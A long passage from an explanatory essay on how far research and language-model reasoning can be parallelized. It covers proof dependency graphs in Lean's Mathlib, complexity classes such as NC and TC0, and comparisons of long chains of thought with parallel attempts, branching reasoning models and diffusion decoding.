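All this is hard to apply to research mainly because nobody has the graph at the start. Suppose the analysis in the example reveals a fault in experiment A, and the agents have to repeat both the experiment and the analysis. That adds 26 agent-days of work and ten days to the longest chain, so the span rises to 30 days and the ceiling falls from 5 to 4.2. The agents couldn't have known this until they finished the analysis.

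Brent's theorem still holds when a group discovers its tasks as it goes, because greedy scheduling only requires knowing which steps are ready now. The group can therefore finish in at most twice the time the best schedule for those tasks would take. But it can't calculate in advance how long the project will take or how many workers it can use, or tell which of the ready steps lies on the critical path.

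Even in mathematics, where the logical connections are exact, the dependency graph can be hard to foresee. In *FormaTheoria*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a system of AI agents that translates published proofs into Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. They applied it to parts of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof is spread over hundreds of papers and books. They started the system with three books. When a proof turned out to need a missing result, the system suspended that proof, found and formalized the result, and then resumed. It found twelve more sources this way, which made up 680 of the 1,037 pages it consulted.

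Errors in the sources also held up the work. Two of the books gave a definition with one letter wrong, and a proposition that relied on it stalled until a person found the mistake. While agents reconciled conflicting definitions, the system paused all its other workers, so that part of the job was serial.

Plans made in advance tend to leave things out. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares a mathematician's plan for a few basic facts about lists with the dependencies Lean recorded. The plan had four nodes, while Lean's version had seven nodes and extra arrows. *SquidAgent* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2026), whose scheduler for AI agents uses critical-path costs, reports that plans made by language models usually miss implicit dependencies such as shared naming conventions.

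A dependency graph drawn after the work is finished shows which results the final answer depends on, but not the failed attempts from which people learned where to look. The span of a finished proof may therefore be much shorter than the chain of steps that led to it.

### Dependency depth in formal proofs

Formal mathematics provides unusually good data because software records every dependency. Li and colleagues analyzed the February 2026 version of Mathlib, the largest mathematics library for Lean, both as a set of files that import one another and as a set of declarations, meaning individual definitions and theorems. Nie and colleagues measured the declarations that their system wrote to prove the Bender–Suzuki theorem, one part of the classification. If every step took equally long, the last column below would be the maximum speedup.

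| Graph | Steps | Steps in the longest chain | Steps divided by longest chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib, by file | 7,563 | 154 | 49 |
| Mathlib, by declaration | 308,129 | 84 | About 3,670 |
| Bender–Suzuki proof, by declaration | 30,298 | 459 | 66 |

The two rows for Mathlib describe the same mathematics. The file graph is deeper because a file that needs one theorem can't be compiled until the whole file containing that theorem has been compiled. In a typical import, a file uses only 1.6% of the declarations it brings in. Splitting the files into declarations removes most of this delay, at least in theory. Li and colleagues report an available speedup of 22.4 from compiling the files in parallel, but the division they show for it, 7,563 by 161, gives 47, so their figure is hard to interpret.

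The Bender–Suzuki proof is mostly shallow. Nie and colleagues define a declaration's depth as the length of the longest chain of arrows below it. About 29% of the declarations have depth zero, the median depth is 2, and 90% have a depth of 38 or less. The theorem has a depth of 458. At each depth from 342 to 360, there is exactly one declaration. These 19 declarations form a single chain. Nie and colleagues leave this open, but it follows from their definition, because a declaration at depth 350, for example, must use the only declaration at depth 349.

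Large numbers of workers could therefore have shared most of the proof, but at that point extra workers would have had nothing new to start unless they guessed ahead. The declarations could also look quite different in another version of the proof. An earlier team of mathematicians formalized the Feit–Thompson theorem from largely the same two books as Nie and colleagues' system. The two versions took different routes in places, and in one section the AI-written version has eighty times as many declarations. Splitting one long step into ten consecutive short ones makes that part of the graph ten times deeper, even though the work takes no longer.

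For that reason, measured times are more informative than counts of steps. In a test on another theorem from the project, Glauberman's Z* theorem, Nie and colleagues gave their system correct statements of all the definitions and theorems and asked it only for the proofs. Proving the theorems in sequence took 51.4 hours. Running up to ten provers at once took 12.3 hours, a speedup of 4.2, but used 45.7% more tokens. The longest-running prover needed 7.6 hours, so adding provers could hardly have raised the speedup above about 6.8 unless that prover's task was split up. This is a single theorem, but its limit is far below the 66 in the table, partly because some proofs take much longer than others.

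Logical depth can also overstate how long people have to wait. A mathematician can use a lemma knowing only what it states, and leave the proof to somebody else. Group theorists relied on the classification of finite simple groups for about two decades while one case of its proof was still missing. This is speculation too, and it saves time as long as the unproved lemma turns out to be true. Deciding which lemmas to prove is often harder to parallelize than proving them, since one failed proof may suggest the next lemma.

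### Dependencies in reasoning by language models

Researchers have begun to draw similar graphs for the text that language models write while reasoning. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes one method, which splits the text into steps and then selects the earlier steps that each one builds on. These graphs are less reliable than Lean's because a person or program has to judge which steps depend on which.

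*Parason* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of reasoning steps that could run in parallel. Subtasks are all necessary parts of a solution, like computing two distances that a later formula combines. Trials are alternative attempts, and perhaps only one will work. In one example, a model has to make 24 from the numbers 6, 9, 9 and 10. It tries one combination after another until it reaches 9 × 10 ÷ 6 + 9, although it could have tried many at once.

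Zhang and colleagues examined how nine models reasoned about 100 problems from each of two collections. Across the models, trials made up 50.6% to 76.1% of the parallelizable steps on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, and 37.1% to 68.5% on a collection of mathematics problems. Every model had a lower share on the mathematics problems. The figures for the commercial models come from summaries because the companies hide the full reasoning. If the pattern is general, harder problems offer more speculative parallelism, in which much of the extra work is wasted.

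These percentages don't show how much of the reasoning could run in parallel. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to carry out both subtasks and trials in parallel, and it solved mathematics problems about 1.7 times faster on average with similar accuracy, which suggests that the gain is modest so far.

The length of a model's reasoning is also a poor guide to a problem's span. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) analyzes two ways for a model to work through a dependency graph. With a chain of thought, the model writes out intermediate steps one at a time, so the number of steps grows with the size of the whole graph. With latent thought, it repeatedly processes its internal state without writing anything and can handle all the steps in one layer of the graph at once, so the number of repetitions depends only on the graph's depth. A problem that takes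 a model ten thousand written steps might therefore have a span of twenty or of ten thousand.

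## Problems that seem to need many steps in sequence

A dependency graph describes one way of doing a job, and another method may have a much shorter span. For example, adding numbers in pairs has a shorter span than adding them one after another. In complexity theory, a branch of computer science, researchers study how much time, memory or hardware a problem needs, including whether any method could solve it without a long chain of steps.

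The circuit value problem is the standard example of a problem that seems to have no shortcut. The input is a diagram of logic gates, with a true or false value on each incoming wire. Each gate computes a value from earlier ones. An AND gate gives true if both its inputs are true, an OR gate gives true if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. The task is to find the value of the last gate. One person can go through the gates in order, so a circuit of 1,000 gates takes 1,000 short steps. Several people can share the gates that don't depend on one another, but in some circuits the longest chain of dependent gates is hundreds long, and nobody knows a general method that is much faster than working through that chain one gate at a time.

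### Problems that parallelize well

Theorists count a problem as efficiently parallelizable if a polynomial number of processors (about n^c) can solve any case of size n in a polylogarithmic number of rounds (about (log n)^k), where c and k are fixed. The class of these problems is NC, short for "Nick's class", after the theorist Nicholas Pippenger. The class P contains every problem that one processor can solve in a polynomial number of steps. All of NC lies inside P, because one processor can do the work of all the others in turn and the total number of steps is still polynomial.

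Some problems in NC look serial at first. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and somebody swaps pairs of cups 1,024 times. Following the ball takes 1,024 steps. But two successive swaps amount to one rearrangement of the cups, and so do two successive rearrangements. A group with a written list of the swaps could combine them in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, and have the overall rearrangement after ten rounds.

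The determinant, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers, is a more surprising case. The textbook method clears the grid one column at a time and can't start a column until it has finished the previous one. Another method uses only additions and multiplications. The theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that any polynomial-size calculation of this kind has an equivalent with a depth of about (log n)², as long as the degree of the polynomial it computes doesn't grow too fast.

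| Problem, with n = 1,024 | Steps in a row with the obvious method | Approximate rounds with enough processors |
|---|---|---|
| Adding n numbers | 1,023 | 10 |
| Following n swaps of five cups | 1,024 | 10 |
| Determinant of an n-by-n grid | About 1,000 | Some multiple of 100 |
| Evaluating a circuit n gates deep | 1,024 | No polylogarithmic method known |

The definition of NC allows very many processors. If c is 3, a problem of size 1,024 could take more than a billion. The definition also describes how requirements grow with problem size, so it may mean little at a particular size. For n = 1,024, (log n)³ is 1,000, which is hardly better than doing the steps in order.

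### P-completeness and an unproved belief

A problem in P is P-complete if a fast parallel method can translate every other problem in P into it. Richard Ladner showed in 1975 that the circuit value problem is P-complete, roughly because a circuit can imitate each step of any computer program. If anyone found a polylogarithmic method for it that used polynomially many processors, every problem in P would have one too, and NC would equal P. Theorists have since found many other P-complete problems but no such method for any of them, which is a large part of why they believe NC and P are different.

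Nobody appears to have proved yet that NC and P differ, although AI systems settled several famous related questions in late 2026. In October, an OpenAI model proved L = BPL, which means that randomness adds no power to computers with very little memory. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, counts this among the great conjectures about randomness. Such computers, with or without randomness, were already known to solve only problems in NC, so the proof doesn't separate NC from P. None of the other computer science results listed in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) separates them either.

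In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the conjecture that P ≠ NP. Fortnow explains that the closest statement about ordinary logic circuits would be that some counting problems have no polynomial-size circuits with a depth of about (log n)². The new proofs don't imply this statement. These counting problems are at least as hard as anything in P, so a proof that some problem in P has no shallow polynomial-size circuits would have proved the statement too. The circuit version of NC ≠ P was therefore still open when Fortnow wrote on November 24.

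The known limits on circuits are also much weaker than a proof that NC ≠ P would need. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that another November paper contains the first lower bound of its kind to grow faster than the size of the input, showing that checking whether all the items in a list are different takes at least n times a power of log n gates. A proof that NC ≠ P would have to rule out shallow circuits with n² gates, n¹⁰⁰ gates or any other fixed power of n.

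The belief that NC ≠ P could also be wrong. AI systems recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long certain logic puzzles take to solve. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes lowering an estimate of the chance that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after that refutation, then raising it to 96% after the proofs of VP ≠ VNP. P ≠ NP is a different conjecture, but the case for each is mostly that many clever people have failed to find a fast method.

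### What a language model can do in one pass

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, processes all its input tokens in parallel, through a fixed number of layers. A longer input adds work to each layer but doesn't add layers. Liu and colleagues summarize what William Merrill, Ashish Sabharwal, David Chiang and others have proved about such networks. If the number of layers and the numerical precision stay fixed, and the width grows no faster than some power of the input length, then everything the network can compute in one forward pass lies in a class called TC0.

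TC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve using AND, OR and NOT gates plus threshold gates, which check whether enough of their inputs are true. Gates can have any number of inputs. The class includes adding a list of numbers, multiplying two large numbers and sorting. The exact class for a transformer depends on how theorists idealize it. *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Svete and Sabharwal, 2025) uses a stricter model, which falls within AC0, a smaller class without threshold gates.

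The five cups illustrate the limits of fixed depth. They form a simple automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads its input one symbol at a time. The ball's position is the state, and each swap is a symbol. Constant-depth circuits in AC0 provably can't simulate every automaton. For TC0, the limit depends on an unproved assumption. David Barrington showed in the 1980s that composing rearrangements of five objects is as hard as any problem that logarithmic-depth circuits can solve. If some of those problems lie outside TC0, as most theorists believe, no fixed number of layers can track the cups through swap lists of every length.

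A chain of thought removes this limit. The model can write down the ball's position after each swap, and one forward pass is enough to work out the next position from the previous one and the next swap. In 2024, Merrill and Sabharwal, and separately Zhiyuan Li and colleagues, proved that transformers can compute more when they write intermediate tokens. The circuit value problem shows why the gain is so large. A model can write the value of one gate per step, since each value depends only on the type of gate and one or two values already in the text. A circuit with T gates therefore takes about T steps. Any problem in P has circuits of polynomial size, so a polynomial number of steps is enough to solve it, even if it is P-complete.

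A chain of thought still can't take advantage of parallel structure, a limit that Svete and Sabharwal call its "sequentiality bottleneck". In one example, evaluating an arithmetic expression takes eleven steps in sequence, but only three rounds if the model can work on independent parts at the same time. A model that writes down the ball's position after each of 1,024 swaps takes 1,024 steps to solve a problem that parallel work could solve in ten rounds.

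These theorems describe what a network could compute with the right weights, which training may not find. They also cover inputs of unlimited length, while real inputs are finite. If combining pairs of rearrangements took two layers per round, a 100-layer network would be deep enough for 2⁵⁰ swaps, about a quadrillion, which is far more than any actual list would contain. But a circuit with a chain of 1,000 gates and no shortcut is too deep for the same network to evaluate in one pass.

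### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu and colleagues apply this theory to machine learning in general. Their Serial Scaling Hypothesis is that progress on many important problems, including reasoning, decision-making and modeling systems that change over time, requires more serial computation, not just more parallel computation.

Liu and colleagues call a problem parallel if it belongs to the class TC, and inherently serial if it doesn't. TC is defined like TC0 except that the depth can be polylogarithmic, and it equals the class NC. This definition of "inherently serial" also covers problems outside P, some of which would take a single processor longer than the age of the universe. They acknowledge that the main obstacle for such problems is the amount of computation, and that their hypothesis applies most directly to problems of practical difficulty.

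Their hard sudoku example is best read as an illustration. An ordinary puzzle has a fixed size, so a theory about how work grows with size doesn't apply to it. Sudoku on grids of any size is NP-complete, which probably puts it outside P, and people can share the search for a solution by each trying a different digit in the same blank.

Rule 110 is a better example. It is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each on or off. A cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbors, so eight simple rules, one for each combination, determine everything that happens. Yet Rule 110 can carry out any computation that a general-purpose computer can. A fast parallel method for predicting a cell's state many steps later would therefore also solve a huge range of other problems quickly.

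An inherently serial problem can still have a large speedup. Filling in a grid 1,000 cells wide and 1,000 rows long takes a million updates. All the updates in a row can happen at once, so 1,000 workers finish in 1,000 rounds instead of a million, a speedup of 1,000. If the width and the number of rows both double, 2,000 workers get a speedup of 2,000, but the answer takes twice as long to arrive. The theory implies that the wait must grow faster than any power of the logarithm of the problem's size, as long as the number of workers is polynomial in that size, but it puts no ceiling on the speedup here.

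The argument about moving bodies has the same form. Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli showed in 1982 that billiard balls bouncing off one another and off walls can act as a computer. A method that could skip ahead in every such system would therefore skip ahead in every computation. Liu and colleagues extend this to predicting video. A model that keeps a record of every object's position and motion needs little computation to predict the next frame, but if it loses track of an object that has gone behind something, it may have to replay everything since the object was last visible. Keeping a record of the objects can thus replace a long chain of steps with a short one.

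They also prove that in some constructed decision problems, even an approximately optimal strategy is inherently serial. A computer can generate many complete sequences of events at random and check them in parallel, but the number needed to find a consistent one grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. A research group faces the same exponential growth when it tries to prepare for every outcome many decisions ahead.

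Liu and colleagues summarize the consequences for different kinds of model in a table, which is given here in slightly plainer terms.

| Method | Runs in parallel? | Can solve inherently serial problems? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple feedforward network | Yes | No |
| Transformer, single pass | Yes | No |
| State-space model such as Mamba, single pass | Yes | No |
| Recurrent network, which updates a memory step by step | No | Yes |
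| Network that repeats its layers | No | Yes |
| Chain of thought | No | Yes |
| Diffusion model built on a TC0 network | Not at present | No |

The last row comes from their new theorem, which has its own conditions. The rest of the table follows almost directly from the definitions, because a model that finishes in a few rounds can't solve a problem that needs many. It is harder to determine which real problems belong in the serial category.

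### How often ordinary reasoning meets the hard cases

Liu and colleagues' argument concerns exact answers in the worst case. They allow exceptions for easy instances and good approximations, and these exceptions matter a great deal for ordinary reasoning.

Even a very deep circuit can be easy to evaluate. Suppose a circuit has 1,000 gates in a row, each an AND or an OR that combines the previous result with a new value chosen by a coin toss. An AND gate whose new value is false gives false whatever the previous result was, and an OR gate whose new value is true gives true. So each gate has a 50% chance of making everything before it irrelevant. Someone working backward from the end would need to check only two gates on average, and more than 20 in about one circuit in a million. Many practical questions have a similar structure. An engineer who learns that a bridge design fails a safety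 test can reject it without finishing the analysis.

A chain is also easier to shorten if little information passes from one step to the next. The cups can be in many arrangements, but the ball is always in one of five places. In the earlier example of a project with 20 decisions in a row, covering every possible history took over a million tasks. If the project could only be in one of five situations at each stage, a group could work out the next step from every situation at all 20 stages, which takes at most 100 tasks. They could do these all at once and then look up the path that applied. This doesn't work if each step depends on many details of what came before, because even 20 yes-or-no details allow more than a million combinations.

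The claim that mathematical questions are inherently serial is weaker than the claims about Rule 110 and billiard balls. Liu and colleagues represent a grade-school word problem as a graph of arithmetic operations, and evaluating such graphs is P-complete in general. But the general problem includes repeated squaring, which doubles the degree at every step. Word problems mostly add quantities and multiply them by given rates, so the degree stays low. The result Fortnow describes shows that long calculations of this kind have shallow equivalents, so resembling a P-complete problem is not enough to make word problems inherently serial.

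Some useful tasks seem to need many steps in sequence, and a few exist because of this requirement. Cryptographers use repeated squaring to build time-lock puzzles, which are supposed to take a set amount of time to open however many computers work on them. Research problems aren't designed either to resist shortcuts or to have them.

Liu and colleagues extend their argument to competition mathematics, where the difficult part is finding the right approach. This search may not have to be sequential, since several people can try different approaches at once unless they need to learn from each failure to choose the next attempt. How often that happens depends on the people and the problem, so it can't be derived from complexity theory.

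They also cite experiments, including some in which longer reasoning did better than many short attempts. In another experiment, researchers trained neural networks to control a simulated humanoid body, and a network with eight layers of 256 units outperformed one with four layers of 4,096 units. This is good evidence that depth can be worth more than a lot of extra width, but not that controlling the body is inherently serial, since eight layers is still a fixed depth.

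## One long chain of thought or many short ones

A language model can use a fixed number of tokens to write one long chain of thought, or to make many separate attempts at a question, from which one answer is then picked. The long chain takes time because the model must write its tokens one after another. Separate attempts can run at the same time, so together they take little longer than one short attempt. If both approaches worked equally well for the same number of tokens, extra processors could speed up almost any piece of reasoning.

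A model normally ends its reasoning by generating a specific token, but an operator can make it continue. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a method called budget forcing, which blocks that token and adds the word "Wait" to encourage the model to re-examine what it has written.

### Voting and checking

If each attempt at a problem independently has a 10% chance of being right, the chance that 22 attempts all fail is 0.9²², or about 10%. With a perfect checker, 22 copies of a model working in parallel would therefore have about a 90% chance of finding a right answer in the time one attempt takes. A single copy that checked each attempt and stopped at the first right one, or after 22, would need about nine attempts on average. The 22 copies give a speedup of about 9 but do about 2.4 times the work.

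Harder problems take many more attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, it takes 230 attempts to have a 90% chance of at least one right answer. If each has a 0.1% chance, it takes about 2,300. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) notes that once a model has solved the easy problems, each further problem often requires exponentially more computation.

An average success rate can also hide problems that the model almost never solves. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, tested a 36-billion-parameter model on 456 hard competitive programming problems. It solved about 38% of them in one attempt, but 256 attempts at each problem produced a right answer to only about 73%. If it had had a 38% chance on every problem, a dozen attempts at each would have produced a right answer to nearly all of them.

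A right answer is useful only if somebody can recognize it. Majority voting, also called self-consistency, picks the answer that the most attempts agree on. It needs no checker, but it works only when answers are easy to compare, as numbers are. With more attempts, the vote settles on the model's most common answer, whether or not it is right. A right answer that turns up 10% of the time will eventually win if every wrong answer is rarer. But if one wrong answer turns up 15% of the time, a vote over a thousand attempts is far less likely to be right than a single attempt.

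Best-of-N selection uses a checker to score N attempts and picks the highest-scoring one. The checker can be a program that runs tests, a model trained to judge answers, or the same model that wrote them. Even a fairly good checker can limit the gains. Suppose that, in the example with a 10% success rate, the checker accepts every right answer but also 10% of the wrong ones. It will accept almost as many wrong answers as right ones, so an accepted answer chosen at random will be right only about 53% of the time, however many attempts there are.

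Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, measured how much the result depends on the way an answer is chosen from several attempts. Five low-cost models each wrote three programs for each of 100 problems. In 457 of the 500 cases, at least one of the three programs was correct. Submitting the program that passed the most of the problem's example tests gave 453 correct answers. Letting each model choose among its own programs gave only 376, largely because the model often failed to return a usable choice. Submitting the first available program in those cases raised the number to 437.

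On mathematics problems, which don't come with example tests, judging gave 186 correct answers out of 292 and voting gave 182. That difference could be due to chance, and voting cost 12–21% less.

### When a long chain wins

In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) constructed a task on which one long chain of thought can match exponentially many short ones. The model receives a shuffled list of links between numbered points, along with a starting point and two possible destinations. The links form two separate networks, and the model has to work out which destination is in the same network as the starting point.

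In the simplest version, each network is a single line of points, with the start at one end. Mirtaheri and colleagues assume that a model can look up the neighbors of only one point per step. They prove that if a chain has fewer than about half as many steps as the line has links, its answer is no better than a coin toss. A vote over a thousand such answers is no better either, so extra attempts don't help.

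A second version has a series of junctions, with a short route and a long route from each junction to the next. The model can't tell which is which until it has followed them. When there are many junctions, a chain somewhat more than twice as long as the shortest path almost always succeeds. A chain less than one and a half times as long succeeds only if its choices of route are luckier than average, and the probability of that falls exponentially as the number of junctions grows. Majority voting over these shorter chains therefore needs exponentially many of them.

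Mirtaheri and colleagues also prove a weaker result without the assumption about looking up neighbors. It relies instead on the unproved belief that TC0 doesn't contain every problem a computer with very little memory can solve. If so, a vote over any polynomial number of constant-length chains does hardly better than guessing on some networks, while one chain of polynomial length can succeed on all of them. This is because the short chains and the vote together still amount to a constant-depth circuit.

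Their experiments are consistent with this. They trained small transformers on networks with dead ends and up to five junctions. A model trained to write only the shortest path found no valid path on any of the five-junction networks, while a model trained on longer searches, with wrong turns and backtracking, solved all of them. The short-path model's results closely followed the odds of guessing every turn correctly, which are 1 in 768 for five junctions. At those odds, a 90% chance of at least one success would require nearly 1,800 attempts. Three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters each showed a similar pattern on a simpler network, where extra attempts became useful only once the chains reached roughly a thousand tokens.

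The task can still be done in parallel. A group could work out which points lie within two links of each other, pool the results to find those within four links, then eight, and so on. Ten rounds would cover a path of 1,024 links, and a polynomial number of workers would be enough. The short attempts fail because none can use what the others found. The exponential gap is therefore between one long chain and many isolated short ones, and is much weaker evidence about workers who share their results.

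Very long chains use more computation per token, because a standard transformer compares each new token with all the earlier ones. These comparisons take ten times as much computation in one chain of 100,000 tokens as in ten chains of 10,000. Mirtaheri and colleagues found that once chains were long enough for the task, extra computation was better used for more attempts than for longer chains.

### Equal budgets on real benchmarks

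On ordinary test questions, the results are mixed. In *The Sequential Edge*, Sharma and Chopra (2025) gave five open models three, six or nine attempts of up to 4,096 tokens each at questions from the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The attempts were made either in sequence, where each could build on the previous ones, or independently in parallel, with the final answer chosen by vote. The sequential method did better in 43 of 45 comparisons.

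Wen, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ParaThinker*, compared one chain of up to 128,000 tokens with a vote over eight chains of up to 16,000 each and reached the opposite conclusion. Zhang, Guo and colleagues had their model either check and revise one program repeatedly or write several programs and pick the one it rated highest. Yang and colleagues allowed up to four times the tokens of a single answer, either to criticize and revise one answer or to write three and judge them.

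| Model | Test | Budget per problem | Sequential | Parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | AIME 2025 | Up to 24,576 tokens | 76.7% | 30.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | GPQA Diamond | Up to 24,576 tokens | 74.8% | 73.7% |
| Seed-OSS-36B, with further training | Competitive programming | About 160,000 tokens | 49% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5 billion parameters | AIME 2024 | Up to 128,000 tokens | 27.4% | 41.0% |
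| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7 billion parameters | AIME 2024 | Up to 128,000 tokens | 52.7% | 68.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 60 competition mathematics problems | Up to four times one answer | 80.0% | 86.7% |

The token limits probably explain much of the disagreement. In *ThreadWeaver* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an 8-billion-parameter model trained to reason sequentially used an average of 19,400 tokens on AIME 2024 problems. If the models in Sharma and Chopra's test needed anything like that, 4,096 tokens would often have been too few to finish a solution. Unlike independent attempts, attempts that build on one another can get around this limit.

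Wen and colleagues' limits have the opposite problem. Their smaller model scored 26.1% with a limit of 16,000 tokens and at most 28.3% with higher limits. It probably stopped well before 128,000 tokens on many problems, or used the extra tokens badly. The eight parallel chains may therefore have used far more computation than the single chain, even though the limits were equal.

In the test by Yang and colleagues, the parallel method cost 17.6 cents per problem with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and the sequential one cost 9.6 cents. A stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, got 95% of the same problems right in a single attempt, at 10.3 cents per problem. At those prices, paying for the stronger model was a better choice than either method.

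The programming comparison by Zhang, Guo and colleagues is the fairest of these, since it counts the tokens the model actually used. However, they had trained the model on the same cycle of checking and revising, which may have favored the sequential method. Revision stopped helping at about 500,000 tokens per problem, when the model was solving about 55% of the problems. Separate attempts still helped beyond that point. Running 16 of these revision chains at once raised the figure to about 61%, but used 7.6 million tokens per problem, about 15 times as many.

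One reason may be that a model has trouble abandoning a bad start. Wen and colleagues took the first 100 to 1,600 tokens of solutions that had ended in a wrong answer and had the model continue them. The model recovered less often when the faulty beginning was longer, a problem they call "tunnel vision". Separate attempts help because each one starts afresh.

A long chain can also be a sign that the model is lost. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compares several chains for the same question. On mathematics benchmarks, the shortest chain was right more often than a randomly chosen one, by an average of 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points depending on the model, and the longest was right less often than a random one. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that on several AIME problems, accuracy rose with chain length to a peak, then fell.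 These are correlations, so they don't show that cutting a long chain short would have improved its answer. The written chain is also an imperfect measure of serial depth, since a model can work out some steps within a forward pass without writing them down.

Extra attempts are harder to use when a model acts on its surroundings, because a bad attempt may leave changes that affect the next one. Yang and colleagues therefore had models draft several plans for each of 160 tasks in simulated apps and carry out only one. Average success fell by more than four percentage points, but two of the five models often failed to produce a usable plan or choice, so the average is poor evidence about whether comparing plans helps. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash improved slightly, from 78 completed tasks to at most 82. When it instead reviewed its own progress every two steps, it completed only 55.

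### Models that branch and merge their reasoning

Separate attempts waste work when they all repeat the same opening steps. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) describes a method in which a model writes one chain, then starts new branches at points where it was uncertain. The method was about as accurate as ordinary voting but used 7–30% fewer tokens and took 38–57% less time to run.

In adaptive parallel reasoning, the model learns to decide when to divide the work. In ThreadWeaver, built by Lian and colleagues, the model starts by writing an ordinary chain of thought. When it reaches a part that it can divide, it writes a numbered outline of the subtasks. A separate program then has the model work on all the subtasks at once, in threads that can't see one another's text. When every thread has finished, the program joins their text, and the model continues with all of it in view. The model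 can branch and merge several times in one solution.

Lian and colleagues first used GPT-5 to rewrite ordinary chains into this format, which gave them 959 training examples. They then trained the model on its own correct solutions, and finally used reinforcement learning with a bonus for correct solutions that shortened the longest path. They kept the bonus small so that the model wouldn't lose accuracy as it got faster.

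The finished model averaged 71.9% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 72.2% for a version trained to reason sequentially. Its longest chain averaged 13,200 tokens, down from 15,100 for the sequential version, a speedup of 1.14. The average speedup per problem ranged from 1.03 on AIME 2025 to 1.53 on Minerva Math, where many problems contain independent calculations. On AIME 2024, ThreadWeaver generated about 9% more tokens in total than the sequential version, but its longest chain was 13% shorter.

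Lian and colleagues also timed 50 problems. ThreadWeaver averaged 142 seconds with four graphics processors, and ordinary sequential writing averaged 162 seconds with one. Amdahl's formula then implies that about 83% of the one-processor run was serial and that the maximum speedup is 1.2. The true serial share of the reasoning is probably lower, because Lian and colleagues attribute the limit partly to threads of unequal length and the overhead of managing them.

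A model that merges several branches has to wait for the slowest, as *Second Thought* (2026) points out. ParaThinker avoids the wait by stopping every path as soon as one finishes. It starts each path with a different special token, which steers the paths toward different approaches. The model then reads all the reasoning, finished or not, and writes one answer. With eight paths, the smaller model scored 48.1% on AIME 2024 when it stopped early, compared with 42.5% when it waited for every path to finish. This fits the finding that the longest chains are often the worst.

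Learning to merge the paths helped the smaller model more than the larger one. Across four mathematics benchmarks, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of ParaThinker averaged 63.2%, compared with 60.4% for a majority vote over the original model's answers. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the figures were 77.0% and 76.4%. Wen and colleagues also timed the original small model on one graphics processor and found that writing 16 paths took less than twice as long as writing one. The processor spends most of its time fetching data from memory, and each fetch of the model's weights can serve every path. A busy server already shares these fetches among many users' questions, so extra paths would probably add more time there.

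Zhang and colleagues report a speedup of about 1.7 for their system, Parason. They calculate it by dividing the total number of tokens the model writes by the number on its longest path. This compares Parason with writing the same text sequentially, so it doesn't show how much faster Parason answers than a good sequential model would. In one comparison on three mathematics benchmarks, a version of Parason with a ratio of 1.71 had a longest path of 15,700 tokens and averaged 80.4% accuracy. ThreadWeaver had a lower ratio, 1.18, but its longest path was shorter, at 13,300 tokens, and its accuracy was 77.6%. Parason's extra parallel work seems to have improved its answers more than it reduced the time to produce them.

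Running times also improved somewhat less than token counts. On AIME 2024, running Parason's branches in parallel instead of one after another made it 1.62 times faster on easy problems, 1.38 times on medium ones and 1.47 times on hard ones. Parallel branches were most useful under a tight limit on the longest path. Reinforcement learning that rewarded dividing work into subtasks raised accuracy from 16.8% to 34.7% when that path was limited to 2,048 tokens, but only from 70.2% to 75.7% when the limit was 24,576.

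Companies offer parallel thinking in some of their strongest models too, but outsiders have trouble measuring it because the companies usually hide the full reasoning. Lian and colleagues cite Google's Gemini Deep Think as an example. An advanced version of it reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. They say Deep Think uses more parallel computation while answering, but caution that its exact mechanism may differ from ordinary voting.

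## Whether diffusion models escape writing one token at a time

A model that splits its reasoning into branches still writes each branch one token at a time. Ordinary language models are autoregressive: they calculate probabilities for the next token from all the tokens so far, pick one, add it to the text and repeat. The probability of a whole text is a product of conditional probabilities:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

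A thousand-token answer therefore takes a thousand forward passes in a row, although the model can read a thousand-token prompt in one.

Diffusion language models are designed to generate text faster by filling in many positions at once over several rounds. Speculative decoding keeps the ordinary model but uses it to check several guessed tokens in each pass.

### How a masked diffusion model writes

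The most common kind of diffusion language model starts with the prompt followed by a row of blanks, or masks. In each round, one forward pass gives probabilities for every possible token at every blank position. The program then commits some predicted tokens and leaves the other positions blank for the next round. *From Bits to Rounds* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a common rule, which commits every token whose probability exceeds a threshold, or only the most likely token if none does. The rounds continue until no blanks are left.

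Suppose the model has to complete "12 × 12 = __, and 6 more makes __". In the first round, it may assign a high probability to 144 for the first blank but not to any number for the second. It fills in 144, and in the next round it only has to add 6. The model doesn't have to work from left to right, so it can start a sudoku with the easiest blanks.

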